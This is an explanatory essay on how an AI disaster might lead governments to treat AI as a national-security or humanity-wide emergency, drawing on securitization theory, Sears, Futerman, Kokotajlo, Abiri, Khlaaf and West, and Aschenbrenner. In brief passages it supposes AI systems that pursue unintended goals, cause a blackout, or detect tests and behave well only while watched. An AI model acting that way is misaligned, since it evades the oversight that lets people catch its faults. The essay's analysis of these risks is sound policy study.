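# Securitization of AI Development After a Disaster

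## What securitization means and why a disaster matters to it

Securitization, a term from the study of international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Terrorism is the standard example. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the subject, points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Yet after September 2001 governments treated terrorism as a danger to society itself, and used this to justify building surveillance programmes, suspending civil rights and going to war. AI could be securitized in the same way if an AI system caused a disaster that society survived. The questions then would be who takes charge of AI, and whether that change in control makes a worse disaster more or less likely.

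A disaster here means an event that does grave harm but leaves society able to recover and choose its response. An AI-run attack that cut off a region's electricity for a month and killed thousands would qualify. Human extinction would not, because nobody would be left to respond. A permanent seizure of power by an AI system, or by the people who control one, would not qualify either, because everyone else would have lost the power to choose. A chatbot that gives someone ruinous legal advice also falls outside the definition, because the harm is too small to make a government rethink who should run the technology.

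### From a claim to an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach is usually called the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. They were writing against a trend of the 1980s, when many scholars tried to extend the idea of security beyond armies to poverty, pollution and human rights, mostly on the assumption that more security is better. Wæver doubted that assumption in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that the word "security" carries a history of war and state defence, and that calling a problem a security problem invites the state to handle it roughly as it would handle an attack. He therefore asked what happens when somebody applies the label, rather than which problems really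 are security problems.

Wæver's account of securitization draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Such a sentence is neither true nor false, but it can fail if the wrong person says it or the circumstances are wrong. Wæver treats an official's claim that something threatens survival as an act of this kind, because by making it, the official asserts a special right to use whatever means will stop the threat.

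The 1998 book breaks the act into parts. A *securitizing actor*, usually someone with office or rank, declares that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, which is whatever the actor says needs protection, such as a state, an economy, a religious community or the planet's climate. The actor asks an *audience*, which may be the public or a small circle of ministers and generals, to tolerate *extraordinary measures*. These are actions that ordinary rules would not permit, such as emergency seizure, secret rules or suspended oversight. The declaration and request together are a *securitizing move*, which becomes securitization if the audience accepts it.

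A week after an AI-run attack on the power grid, a president might tell the legislature that hostile AI threatens the nation's survival and that the army must take over the largest data centres by Friday. If the legislators refuse, hold six months of hearings and pass a licensing law, the president's attempt to securitize AI has failed. AI remains an ordinary political issue, debated in public and settled through budgets, statutes and courts. If the legislators consent, AI moves out of ordinary politics and is handled as an emergency. It can also return to ordinary politics, which the theory calls *desecuritization*.

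For Wæver, a security problem differs in kind from other large problems because it can undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". It takes priority over issues such as schools and pensions because a state that loses a contest for survival can't carry out its plans for them. Wæver takes this logic from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Once two sides enter a test of survival, each has reason to use everything it has, and the contest escalates. This is worrying when the technology is itself hazardous, since a government in such a contest may accept dangers from its own AI systems that a civilian regulator would refuse.

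Securitizing moves often fail. Wæver's own case is the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades their leaders had invoked the safety of the system to put down unwanted change, but when the last crisis came nobody in the ruling circle wanted to make the call to order. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde accordingly list three "facilitating conditions", which Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, sets out:

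- The claim follows the grammar of security, with its talk of survival, urgency and priority over everything else.
- The speaker holds a position of authority that makes this audience likely to believe the claim.
- The alleged threat has features that help the claim along or get in its way.

Stritzel finds parts of the scheme imprecise. He objects that in real cases it is often unclear which audience counts, when it has been persuaded, or whether the idea of a speaker persuading a public fits a dictatorship. This objection matters for AI because a disaster might convince a defence ministry but not the legislature, or both of them but not the companies that own the models and employ the engineers the state would need.

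### What a disaster supplies, and what it leaves open

A disaster mainly affects the third condition. Before one happens, an official who calls AI a threat to survival is making a forecast, which listeners can weigh against other forecasts. Afterwards, the official can point to actual deaths. The disaster also creates urgency, because a second one may follow, and it gets the attention of legislators who previously had no time for AI. It may also change who has the authority to speak. Ministers and reporters look for people who seem to command the means of response, and after an attack on a power grid those people are more likely to work in a military cyber command than in a university department. These are fairly modest inferences from the three conditions, not an observed pattern.

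Harm alone, however, does not make something a security issue. Gideon Futerman, who writes on threats to human survival, illustrates this with two neighbouring countries. Country A builds a coal power plant near the border, and the pollution kills an average of ten citizens of country B every year. Hardly anybody would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five of B's citizens, B would seriously consider an air strike on the launch site, even though the plant kills twice as many people every year.

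On one natural reading, the difference is that the missile has an intention behind it and the smoke does not. Wæver makes a similar observation about environmental damage. Security has traditionally meant a contest between wills, with one state trying to override another, and pollution mostly falls outside "the realm of will" because nobody is aiming it at anyone. He adds that this makes the danger no less serious. Threats without intent can still be securitized, as Covid-19 was when governments confined whole populations to their homes. But the claim is easier to state and to believe when there is an enemy.

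An AI disaster can be hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. The company that built the system would not have meant it to happen, but the system might have pursued a goal that nobody gave it, in a way that looks deliberate to observers, and a human group might have been using it. Suppose foreign criminals steal an AI agent from an American laboratory and give it a vaguer task than they realise, and the agent causes a blackout. One politician can blame a negligent company and call for liability suits and a regulator. Another can blame foreign enemies and argue that they must never again get hold of American models or catch up with them. A scientist may say that the agent did what neither its makers nor its thieves wanted, and that every country now building such agents runs the same risk. All three could make their case without misstating a fact. An investigation into the cause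 will rule out some accounts, but where the cause is mixed, as it is here, what to protect and from whom remains a political choice.

### The nation or humanity

The choice that matters most for AI is between two referent objects, or things to be protected. *National securitization* seeks to protect the nation, usually against a rival state, while *humanity securitization* seeks to protect everyone. The second is a form of *macrosecuritization*, a concept Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver set out in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). A macrosecuritization has a referent object larger than a state and groups many smaller conflicts under one overarching threat. The Cold War was one, although each bloc set out to defend its own way of life rather than the human species.

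The two do not start level. The Copenhagen School had long held, as Buzan and Wæver recount, that most securitization happens between states and similar groups, for two reasons. Such groups find it easy to cast one another as threats, and claims made on behalf of the whole world struggle to find an audience. A president who says the nation is in danger can turn to a legislature, a treasury and an army. Somebody who says humanity is in danger has no equivalent body to turn to and must persuade governments one by one, most of which answer to national publics. (Nathan Sears, a political scientist, later built a theory of why states neglect shared dangers on this contrast.)

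Before any disaster, Americans were already describing AI both as a threat and as a risk. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed twenty-five texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press, coding passages by theme. Technical and scientific groups mostly presented AI as a danger to humanity that called for global coordination. Some government documents spoke of threats, with an adversary and a need for urgent, exceptional action. Others spoke of risks, meaning diffuse future harms that call for monitoring, safety margins and regulation. Passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while passages about militarization overlapped with "adversary" 18 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI leaned heavily towards the language of risk, while a 2024 State Department statement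 used neither vocabulary and treated AI as ordinary policy.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the language of risk as a second kind of securitization. It falls short of the Copenhagen definition because people who use it call for precaution without asking anyone to suspend the rules. It still describes a real alternative, in which a government could respond to an AI disaster much as governments respond to air crashes, with investigators, mandatory fixes and published findings. The study cannot show how likely this is, because its corpus is small, its press sample consists of CNN and *The New York Times*, and the words people use in calm times may not predict the words they would use after mass deaths. It does show that officials would have more than one way to describe the danger.

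Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that national securitization and macrosecuritization can run side by side, and a government may well use both framings. The difference matters when the two call for conflicting measures. Suppose American engineers learn how a safeguard failed, and Chinese laboratories use the same safeguard. Telling the laboratories would protect people everywhere but might also help a rival catch up. A government trying to protect humanity has a strong reason to share the finding, whereas one trying to protect the nation has to weigh what it would give away.

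### Words or routines

Scholars disagree about what brings securitization about. In Wæver's early work, the utterance is itself the act, and its power comes from the words. Stritzel shows that the 1998 book alternates, sometimes on a single page, between this view and another in which securitization is a social process whose speakers, audiences and setting exist before anyone speaks. He favors the second view, as does Thierry Balzacq, who treats securitization as a practical contest of persuasion in which the context, the audience's mood and the available policy tools matter along with the language. The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, goes further and attributes securitization mainly to security professionals such as police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. These professionals turn people and things into threats through watch lists, databases and daily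 work habits, often without any dramatic speech.

Lene Hansen offers a Copenhagen School reply in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011). She argues that when officials follow security routines that nobody is currently making the case for, either audiences accepted the case so thoroughly in the past that nobody needs to repeat it, or they never accepted it. In the second situation, someone can publicize the practice and force the responsible politicians to defend or limit it. She grants that settled routines are especially hard to reverse, since there is no current claim to contest.

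The reply is a good one for practices that outsiders can see, but weaker for secret ones. Hansen herself observes that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public, so people may not demand a return to normal politics even when they would if they knew the facts. For AI, this means that presidential speeches are an incomplete record. A laboratory could gradually become part of the defence establishment without anyone declaring an emergency, through a contract clause, a rule that its safety staff must hold security clearances, or an order to report accidents only to an intelligence agency. Equally, a fierce speech changes little if budgets and reporting lines stay the same, and Wæver accepts this when he says that the speaker must also have the means to block the threat.

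### Whether securitization is bad in itself

The second dispute is over whether securitization is desirable. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", and he and his co-authors treat desecuritization as the better option in the long run. His model was détente, the easing of Cold War tension in Europe. West German leaders reasoned that communist governments would keep treating contact with the West as an attack for as long as they felt in danger, so the West Germans first reassured those governments and then widened trade, travel and talk about human rights. On environmental policy, Wæver collected more specific worries that the security label favours centralised state responses even where these work badly, encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and draws attention away from a country's own contribution to the problem. The last worry applies easily to AI, because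 a government occupied with a rival's models has less attention for the faults in its own.

Claudia Aradau took a harder line. According to Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, she argues that securitization is bad by nature because it always installs fast-track decision-making and always produces categories of enemies. Roe disagrees. He thinks her conclusion depends on a fixed idea of security that both sides of the debate took from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. If security doesn't always have to work that way, Roe argues, securitization can sometimes do good. To judge securitization by its effects, Rita Floyd, another security scholar, asks whether the threat is real, whether the referent object deserves protection, and whether the response suits the threat. Others have argued along similar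 lines that climate change is dangerous enough to warrant emergency treatment.

Roe and Floyd's approach is more useful for the question of AI after a disaster. If securitization were bad by definition, there would be nothing to investigate, and the objection would be little help in judging whether the next AI system is more likely to go wrong. Most of Wæver's reasons are claims about effects, which can be tested against evidence. But a simple tally of good and bad effects might miss one valid point from Wæver and Hansen, that emergency powers are easier to grant than to take back, particularly when the people who hold them also decide what the public may know. A measure that looks sensible in the month after a disaster therefore needs to be judged over the years it is likely to last.

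Moving an issue out of emergency handling also does not guarantee a good result. Hansen distinguishes several ways it can happen. The parties may resolve the underlying danger, or only stabilise it while the larger conflict continues. A new enemy may replace the old one. Or officials may stop talking about the problem while people remain exposed to it. AI could leave the security agenda in this last way, with the models no safer than before.

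### The outcomes at issue

Critics of securitization fear four outcomes in particular. Officials may classify what went wrong, and engineers elsewhere may then repeat the mistake. Defence and intelligence agencies may direct or own the laboratories. Researchers who lack clearances or have inconvenient findings may lose their place in the discussion. International talks may end because each government interprets the other's precautions as preparations for attack, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

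Securitization might also help, a possibility that Wæver reports fairly although he distrusts it. Buzan had observed that the idea of national security has "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". People wanted to call pollution a security issue because they hoped it would then receive the urgency and resources that states normally reserve for defence. An AI disaster might bring the same urgency and resources to safety work. Researchers who now depend on company budgets and philanthropy could receive public money on a military scale, and inspectors could gain the legal power to halt the training of a dangerous model.

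## The view that national-security control would make AI more dangerous

Critics of a national-security takeover accept that governments can find money and legal powers quickly once they believe survival is at stake, but worry about how these would be used. They think a defence ministry that took charge of AI after a disaster would see the technology chiefly as something to possess before a rival does. They expect it would build more capable systems sooner, let fewer people check them, and reject agreements that might slow everyone down. The next system would then be more likely to do serious harm than if the disaster had led to an ordinary regulator or a treaty.

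Most of the theory behind this view comes from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto on why states neglect threats to humanity. He died in 2023, soon after finishing it. A colleague recalls in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that he hoped to turn the dissertation into a book and had proposed a further paper on AI and great power politics. Other people have therefore had to do much of the work of applying his theory to AI.

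### Why great powers neglect shared dangers

Sears began by asking why governments have repeatedly done too little about several technologies that could now kill nearly everyone, even though states claim to protect their people. He called this *macrosecuritization failure*, which occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns that humanity is in danger and proposes extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

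Sears argued that because no world government exists to act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Two accounts of the danger compete within each power, one about protecting humanity and the other about protecting the nation. The powers have room to agree on restraint if the first prevails, but if the second does, each puts its own power first and the shared danger grows. Macrosecuritization therefore fails, in Sears's view, when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the threat itself. In a separate paper, he applied a strict test to eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States had capabilities that could themselves endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI.

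A government can neglect a danger in this way even if it believes the danger is real. Suppose American officials believe that racing ahead with AI carries a 5 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe, while slowing down alone carries a 20 per cent chance that China will gain a lead and use it to dominate the United States. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will race. Chinese officials who believe the same about the United States will race too. Both countries then face a risk of catastrophe that they could have lowered by slowing down together.

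Sears proposed three variables to explain which account wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When the balance between states is shifting, a government has more reason to fear that a rival will overtake it, and to refuse limits on a technology that might decide the contest.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, companies, generals and officials all try to persuade the state, and some of them have much better access than others.
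- **Leaders' beliefs.** A president who thinks a technology could kill everyone will weigh a treaty differently from one who thinks the warnings are exaggerated.

An AI disaster would affect the third variable most directly, because leaders would have seen the harm for themselves. It would probably push the second in the opposite direction. If an attack gives military and intelligence officials a role in the response, people whose job is to watch foreign rivals will have more influence over how governments interpret the disaster. The first variable might hardly change, or it might get worse if the disaster weakened one great power and spared another. Sears's theory therefore implies that even a severe shock will bring governments together only if it changes leaders' minds about AI by more than it strengthens their fear of each other.

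The abstract of Sears's dissertation lists three historical case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onwards. Gideon Futerman, who has done most to apply the theory to AI, lists ten, adding nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. Futerman told a reader that Sears studied three cases in detail and the others more briefly, which explains the difference.

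Even so, the evidence is weaker than a count of ten suggests. AI is the case that people want the theory to explain, so it can't be an independent test of the theory. That leaves two detailed cases that have ended. The effort to control atomic energy failed, while the effort to control biological weapons produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which Futerman counts as at least a partial success.

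### From national survival to a faster race

Futerman set out his argument in 2024, in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had called for an American government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It can be put as four steps:

1. **The nation replaces humanity as the thing to protect.** Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and 6 of "humanity".
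2. **The rival replaces the AI system as the threat.** Of seven uses of the word "existential", Futerman found only one that clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three described a race with China.
3. **Speed becomes a duty.** If the rival is the danger, then every month of delay adds to it. Officials start to see safety tests and technical standards as distractions from the work of staying ahead.
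4. **Pauses and joint projects drop out.** A government that believes supremacy is necessary for survival can't agree to stop, and it can't share the work with the state it is trying to beat.

Futerman adds that governments can race without a serious competitor. American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Once leaders think that losing would be fatal, they have little reason to wait for proof that anyone is competing with them.

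The usual defence of racing is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end and spend the time on safety. Futerman replies that officials would then have to stop treating AI as a contest for national survival just when they seemed closest to winning it, and would have to do so inside an institution they had built, staffed and funded to win. The beliefs that produced the lead make a government less likely to use it to slow down.

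Futerman also sees a danger of war. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage even over states with nuclear weapons. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have a motive to attack before its own deterrent stopped working. The project would need huge data centres and power supplies, which would be hard to hide. Futerman argues that this visibility could also help negotiators, because two governments that could watch each other's construction sites would have some means of checking an agreement not to build.

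The second step is the weakest if the starting point is a disaster, so the four steps describe only one possible outcome. Futerman himself says that national securitization leads to acceleration *unless* people perceive the AI system as the threat. Many people might see it that way after a disaster in which a system plainly acted against the wishes of everyone involved, and then the third and fourth steps would not follow. If the disaster began with stolen models or a foreign sponsor, the rival would be easier to blame.

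The third step also needs some support, because armies generally don't want equipment that could harm their own side. A general who had just watched an AI agent shut down a power grid might insist on more testing before putting a similar agent in charge of anything. Futerman would have to answer that fear of falling behind overrides this caution, which is plausible if a government thinks it is months from defeat but less so if it thinks it has years.

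### Fewer people who can check the work

A government that fears a rival will also want to hide what it is building. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 against secretly training artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). One of his reasons is that secrecy makes the system harder to control, because a secret project can admit only a few of the specialists who study how AI systems come to pursue goals that nobody intended. The rest of the field can't examine the system, dispute the project's conclusions or work on its problems, because they don't know what the project has built. The few inside also share an employer, a deadline and a set of assumptions.

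His other reason is that secrecy could concentrate power. If only a small circle of executives and officials know that a very capable system exists, they can decide whom it will obey before legislators, courts or voters learn about it. This risk would remain even if engineers had solved every technical problem, because someone could use a perfectly obedient system to take control of a government.

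Suppose a secret laboratory employs ten specialists in AI failures, while three hundred more work elsewhere. The ten test the laboratory's system and find nothing wrong. Meanwhile, an outside researcher has discovered that systems of this type sometimes detect a test and behave well until it ends. She has never heard of the laboratory's system, so she has no reason to contact the ten, and they can't legally describe their results to her. The fault goes unnoticed even though nobody has been careless.

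Futerman writes that when control of atomic energy moved into the national-security establishment, scientists who wanted international safeguards lost influence to people who wanted more weapons. He expects something similar for AI. Making decisions in secret would also exclude the public, which he notes often seems to take the risks of AI more seriously than governments do.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that openness helps rivals and thieves. This objection is strong when applied to the model itself, because anyone who copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model can run it. It is much weaker when applied to the model's existence, abilities, safety-test results and instructions. A laboratory could guard the file closely and publish most of this other information. Futerman also supports stronger cyber-security and limits on the spread of trained models, but he thinks governments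 can arrange both through ordinary politics. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, although a test result can occasionally reveal how to build the thing tested, and somebody would have to judge those cases.

### Lower standards in the name of security

Appeals to national security were weakening AI rules before any disaster had occurred. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that the security benefit of each month gained on a rival outweighs any danger that oversight would have removed. Abiri cites as an extreme case a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, and supporters defended it as necessary to beat China, but it never became law.

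Abiri accepts that security is a proper goal, but questions three assumptions that would have to hold for deregulation to serve it. The first is that a lead gained by speed will last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation badly. He finds that well-designed rules often help companies because they then know what to expect. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it leaves the country more exposed to cyber-attacks and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them face these dangers together, which is what "mutually assured" in his title refers to.

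Abiri's evidence is uneven. The gap shrank in a commercial industry that publishes many of its methods, and a defence official could reply that classification would make a lead last longer. Much of the research on rules and innovation concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and pollution limits on factories are a loose guide to limits on AI laboratories. His argument is also about deregulation, which is different from state control. Few politicians would campaign for fewer rules straight after mass deaths, but they might impose strict rules on companies and exempt the government's own projects. Abiri's reasoning would then apply to those projects.

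Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, look more closely at how standards fall. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. Their argument centres on *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Without a threshold, an engineer can't answer the question "how safe is safe enough?" Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, did much of the early work on thresholds for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every ten thousand people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let institutions that answer to the public decide how much risk to accept.

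No such decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, using an arms race with China as the justification. They call this "safety revisionism", in which developers keep the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning. A *safety case*, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI laboratories have used the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a number, a setting or a definition of catastrophe. An engineer who claims the highest standard safety rating for a protective system has to show that it will fail no more than once in every ten thousand times it is needed.

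Khlaaf and West find the same drift in the US Defense Department, which set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. They say the task force relied on general tests of capability instead of the department's established safety methods, and that a new unit for rapid experimentation took over when it ended. They contrast this with aviation, where inspectors approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. A model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence of whether it will identify the right building in a war. Outsiders can't easily correct the mistake, because commercial secrecy covers how a company built the model and military classification covers how the armed forces use it.

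In 2025, Khlaaf and West also doubted that AI was as capable as its makers said. Their argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that doubt, and the lack of a threshold is more serious if systems are more capable.

Their history suggests that rivalry does not always make technology unsafe. Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and West want the US military to keep its own safety standards, which require engineers to remove hazards where they can and reduce the rest. So a security establishment under pressure can work to strict limits, and on their account it does so when someone outside the programme has set those limits and has the authority to enforce them. But Starr observed that military organisations and autocracies tend to put the survival of the group, or of the regime, ahead of harm to individuals. A defence agency that sets its own AI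 thresholds after a disaster would probably tolerate more risk than a legislature would, particularly if it believed the alternative was defeat.

### Do the historical cases support the argument?

Futerman once wrote that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears had defined as an inadequate response to the danger. A commenter objected that nobody can establish facts about the world from a definition. Futerman conceded that he had put the point badly and said that the causal claim, that a national framing *produces* inadequate responses, needs proof. He also called the definition slippery, since he could imagine governments acting effectively without ever accepting that humanity was at stake.

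That concession matters more than he suggests. If governments can deal with a threat to humanity for purely national reasons, the framing is not decisive. Nuclear non-proliferation may be an example. Futerman lists it as a partial success for the humanity framing, along with the ozone hole, nuclear winter and biological weapons. But a state with nuclear weapons gains an advantage when its neighbours have none, so it can support non-proliferation purely out of self-interest. A critic could count non-proliferation as a success for the national-security framing instead, and conclude that this framing sometimes leads to restraint.

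Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that governments tend to impose this kind of restraint on others, not themselves. The nuclear powers worked to stop new countries from getting the bomb while keeping their own arsenals. An equivalent policy for AI would deny advanced models and chips to rivals, companies and criminals while the government's own laboratory continued developing AI. This could well prevent some disasters, but it would not address a fault in the government's own system, which is the danger Futerman and Kokotajlo fear most.

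The small number of cases also leaves room for hindsight bias. Deciding whether the humanity account or the national account "prevailed" in a given year takes judgement, and a scholar who knows that the negotiations collapsed may find it easier to see national fears behind the collapse. Detailed case studies reduce this risk because they can show whether officials turned towards rivalry before the talks failed or only afterwards. The seven shorter cases reduce it less. A stricter test would have one group of researchers classify the language of each period without knowing the result, and a second group rate the result without having read the language.

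A technology's military value might also explain both the framing and the failure. Atomic bombs were decisive weapons, whereas the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had no military value worth fighting over. Governments may describe a technology as a matter of national survival because it promises great power, and refuse to give it up for the same reason. Persuading officials to talk about humanity would then change little. One reader made a similar objection, that Futerman presents a choice between narratives and neglects incentives. If the first country to break an AI treaty could gain permanent dominance, the treaty would be unstable whatever words its signatories used.

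Futerman gives two replies. First, the objection assumes states will gamble for dominance, when many may care more about not being dominated. No country yet has superintelligence, and none can be sure of winning a race to it, so each might prefer that nobody build it. He contrasts this with the 1940s, when the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up the chance of building one first. This reply depends on how leaders would behave in a situation none of them has faced. His second reply, which is stronger, is that even if a treaty would be unstable, national securitization might not be the best choice, since governments could also regulate AI by ordinary means.

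*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the bomb that builds on Sears, accepts that states neglect shared dangers but puts more weight on timing. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people in the 1940s disagreed over whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity at all. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and budgets had formed around the weapons and made them hard to abandon. Social scientists call this the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control while its dangers are still in doubt.

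On this explanation, an early AI disaster could help by creating the agreement about the danger that was missing in 1945. A late one, after armies and economies had come to depend on AI, might only confirm a danger that everybody already knew about and could no longer act on. The summary adds that dangers which rarely materialise attract little attention in any given year, so each generation leaves the problem to the next. To show how AI could follow the same pattern, it borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but one unknown rung kills everyone, and the next step always looks worth taking. A recoverable disaster would at least show the companies that some rungs are dangerous.

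In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) trace the neglect to the state system itself. They argue that sovereign states assume the future has no end, and that a claim that humanity's time may be running out challenges this assumption. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" a threat, treating it as something the world can live with indefinitely. The paper examines the debates over atomic energy in the 1940s and over climate co-operation between 1987 and 1992. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, removing the rival would not be enough, because governments that felt safe from one another might still treat dangerous AI as a permanent problem to manage.

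None of these explanations rules out Sears's. For example, rivalry could delay agreement about a danger until the technology was too entrenched to remove. But the other explanations make it harder to say how much of the past failure came from a national-security framing, and therefore how much safer AI would be without one. The evidence supports a modest version of Futerman's claim, that fear of a rival has been a serious obstacle to agreed limits on dangerous technology, but it doesn't show that national-security control makes every later system worse.

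### What the critics would do instead

Critics who agree that national-security control is dangerous disagree about the alternative. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) keeps the language of security but proposes a policy framework for protecting humankind over many generations, rather than the nation. States and global institutions would provide the protection, chiefly through mutual restraint and by making societies more resilient. Futerman leans the same way and thinks a successful humanity securitization would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics. But he doesn't think a pause depends on it, and argues that governments could agree to one much more easily if they simply avoided treating AI as a contest for national survival.

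The two kinds of security also overlap. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) observes that a state which ignores threats to civilisation also fails at national security, because it will not survive civilisation's collapse. A defence minister could in principle adopt Sears's policy out of self-interest. But the minister has to weigh a danger shared with everyone against a danger posed by someone in particular, and Sears's cases suggest that the second usually feels more pressing.

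Other critics would rather not declare an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a language of risk in American documents, which suits ordinary regulation better. Futerman agrees that much existing safety work, such as model testing and technical standards, doesn't need emergency measures. Ordinary regulation leaves room for argument and correction, and officials don't have to identify an enemy before they can act. However, a regulator that needs two years to write a rule may be too slow to prevent a second disaster if one could follow the first within weeks.

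Khlaaf and West reject part of Sears's premise as well as his remedy. They consider claims that AI threatens human existence speculative, and they think these claims have helped companies escape ordinary safety engineering by moving attention from measurable failures to hypothetical ones. They want elected bodies, courts and civil society to decide how many deaths and injuries are acceptable for each use of AI, and engineers to prove before deployment that a system stays below that level. Their approach would catch many faults in a targeting system or a power-grid controller. It is less obvious how anyone would set a numerical threshold for the general-purpose agents Futerman has in mind, which might do things their designers never listed.

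Sears's remedy has critics within security studies. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that national-security practices can simply carry over to the whole planet. Those practices developed around states, with their sovereign decisions and emergency powers. If humanity becomes the thing to protect, somebody has to decide what it needs and what may be done to secure it, and the most powerful states are best placed to do so. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They note that governments have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and did not always count everyone as fully human.

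After an AI disaster, the country with the most advanced laboratories might declare that unlicensed AI development anywhere endangers mankind. It might demand the right to inspect foreign data centres, and to disable any it was not allowed to inspect, while licensing its own. It could present all of this as protecting humanity. Other governments would probably see a bid for permanent dominance and start building in secret, which would bring back the rivalry that the appeal to humanity was supposed to end.

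Hobson and Corry also worry about security measures that address risks as well as threats. A government can remove a threat, such as a missile on its launcher, and then stand down. Risks are the conditions that make harm possible, such as knowledge of how to build missiles. They never entirely disappear, so measures against them can grow without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let small groups destroy civilisation. Anyone with a computer can contribute something to AI development, so a permanent emergency meant to prevent dangerous AI could reach far into ordinary life.

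## The view that dangerous AI belongs under national-security control

Many people who want national-security agencies in charge of advanced AI fear the technology as much as critics of that approach do. They think a private company should not control something that could kill millions of people, and that only the state can keep foreign spies out, order a halt and answer to voters for the result. In their view, a government that took over AI after a disaster should have done so earlier.

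### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He said his main claim was a prediction, not an endorsement, but he also argued that a government project was better than the alternatives.

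Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the theft of a model's *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up the model. A spy who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the chips or the years of research. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't protect the weights from a determined government. State hackers have broken into phones using only the phone number, and have got inside a nuclear programme whose computers were cut off from the internet. By Aschenbrenner's account, Google DeepMind rated its own security 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 gave some chance of resisting the most capable states. He also cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft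 below ten per cent.

Companies also have little incentive to adopt strict security. If it slows research by a tenth, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, although the country would gain if all of them adopted it. The state could impose it on every company. The state can also vet employees, threaten leakers with prison, and have the National Security Agency attack the laboratory's defences to find weaknesses. Aschenbrenner's secure laboratory would have data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in sealed rooms, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.

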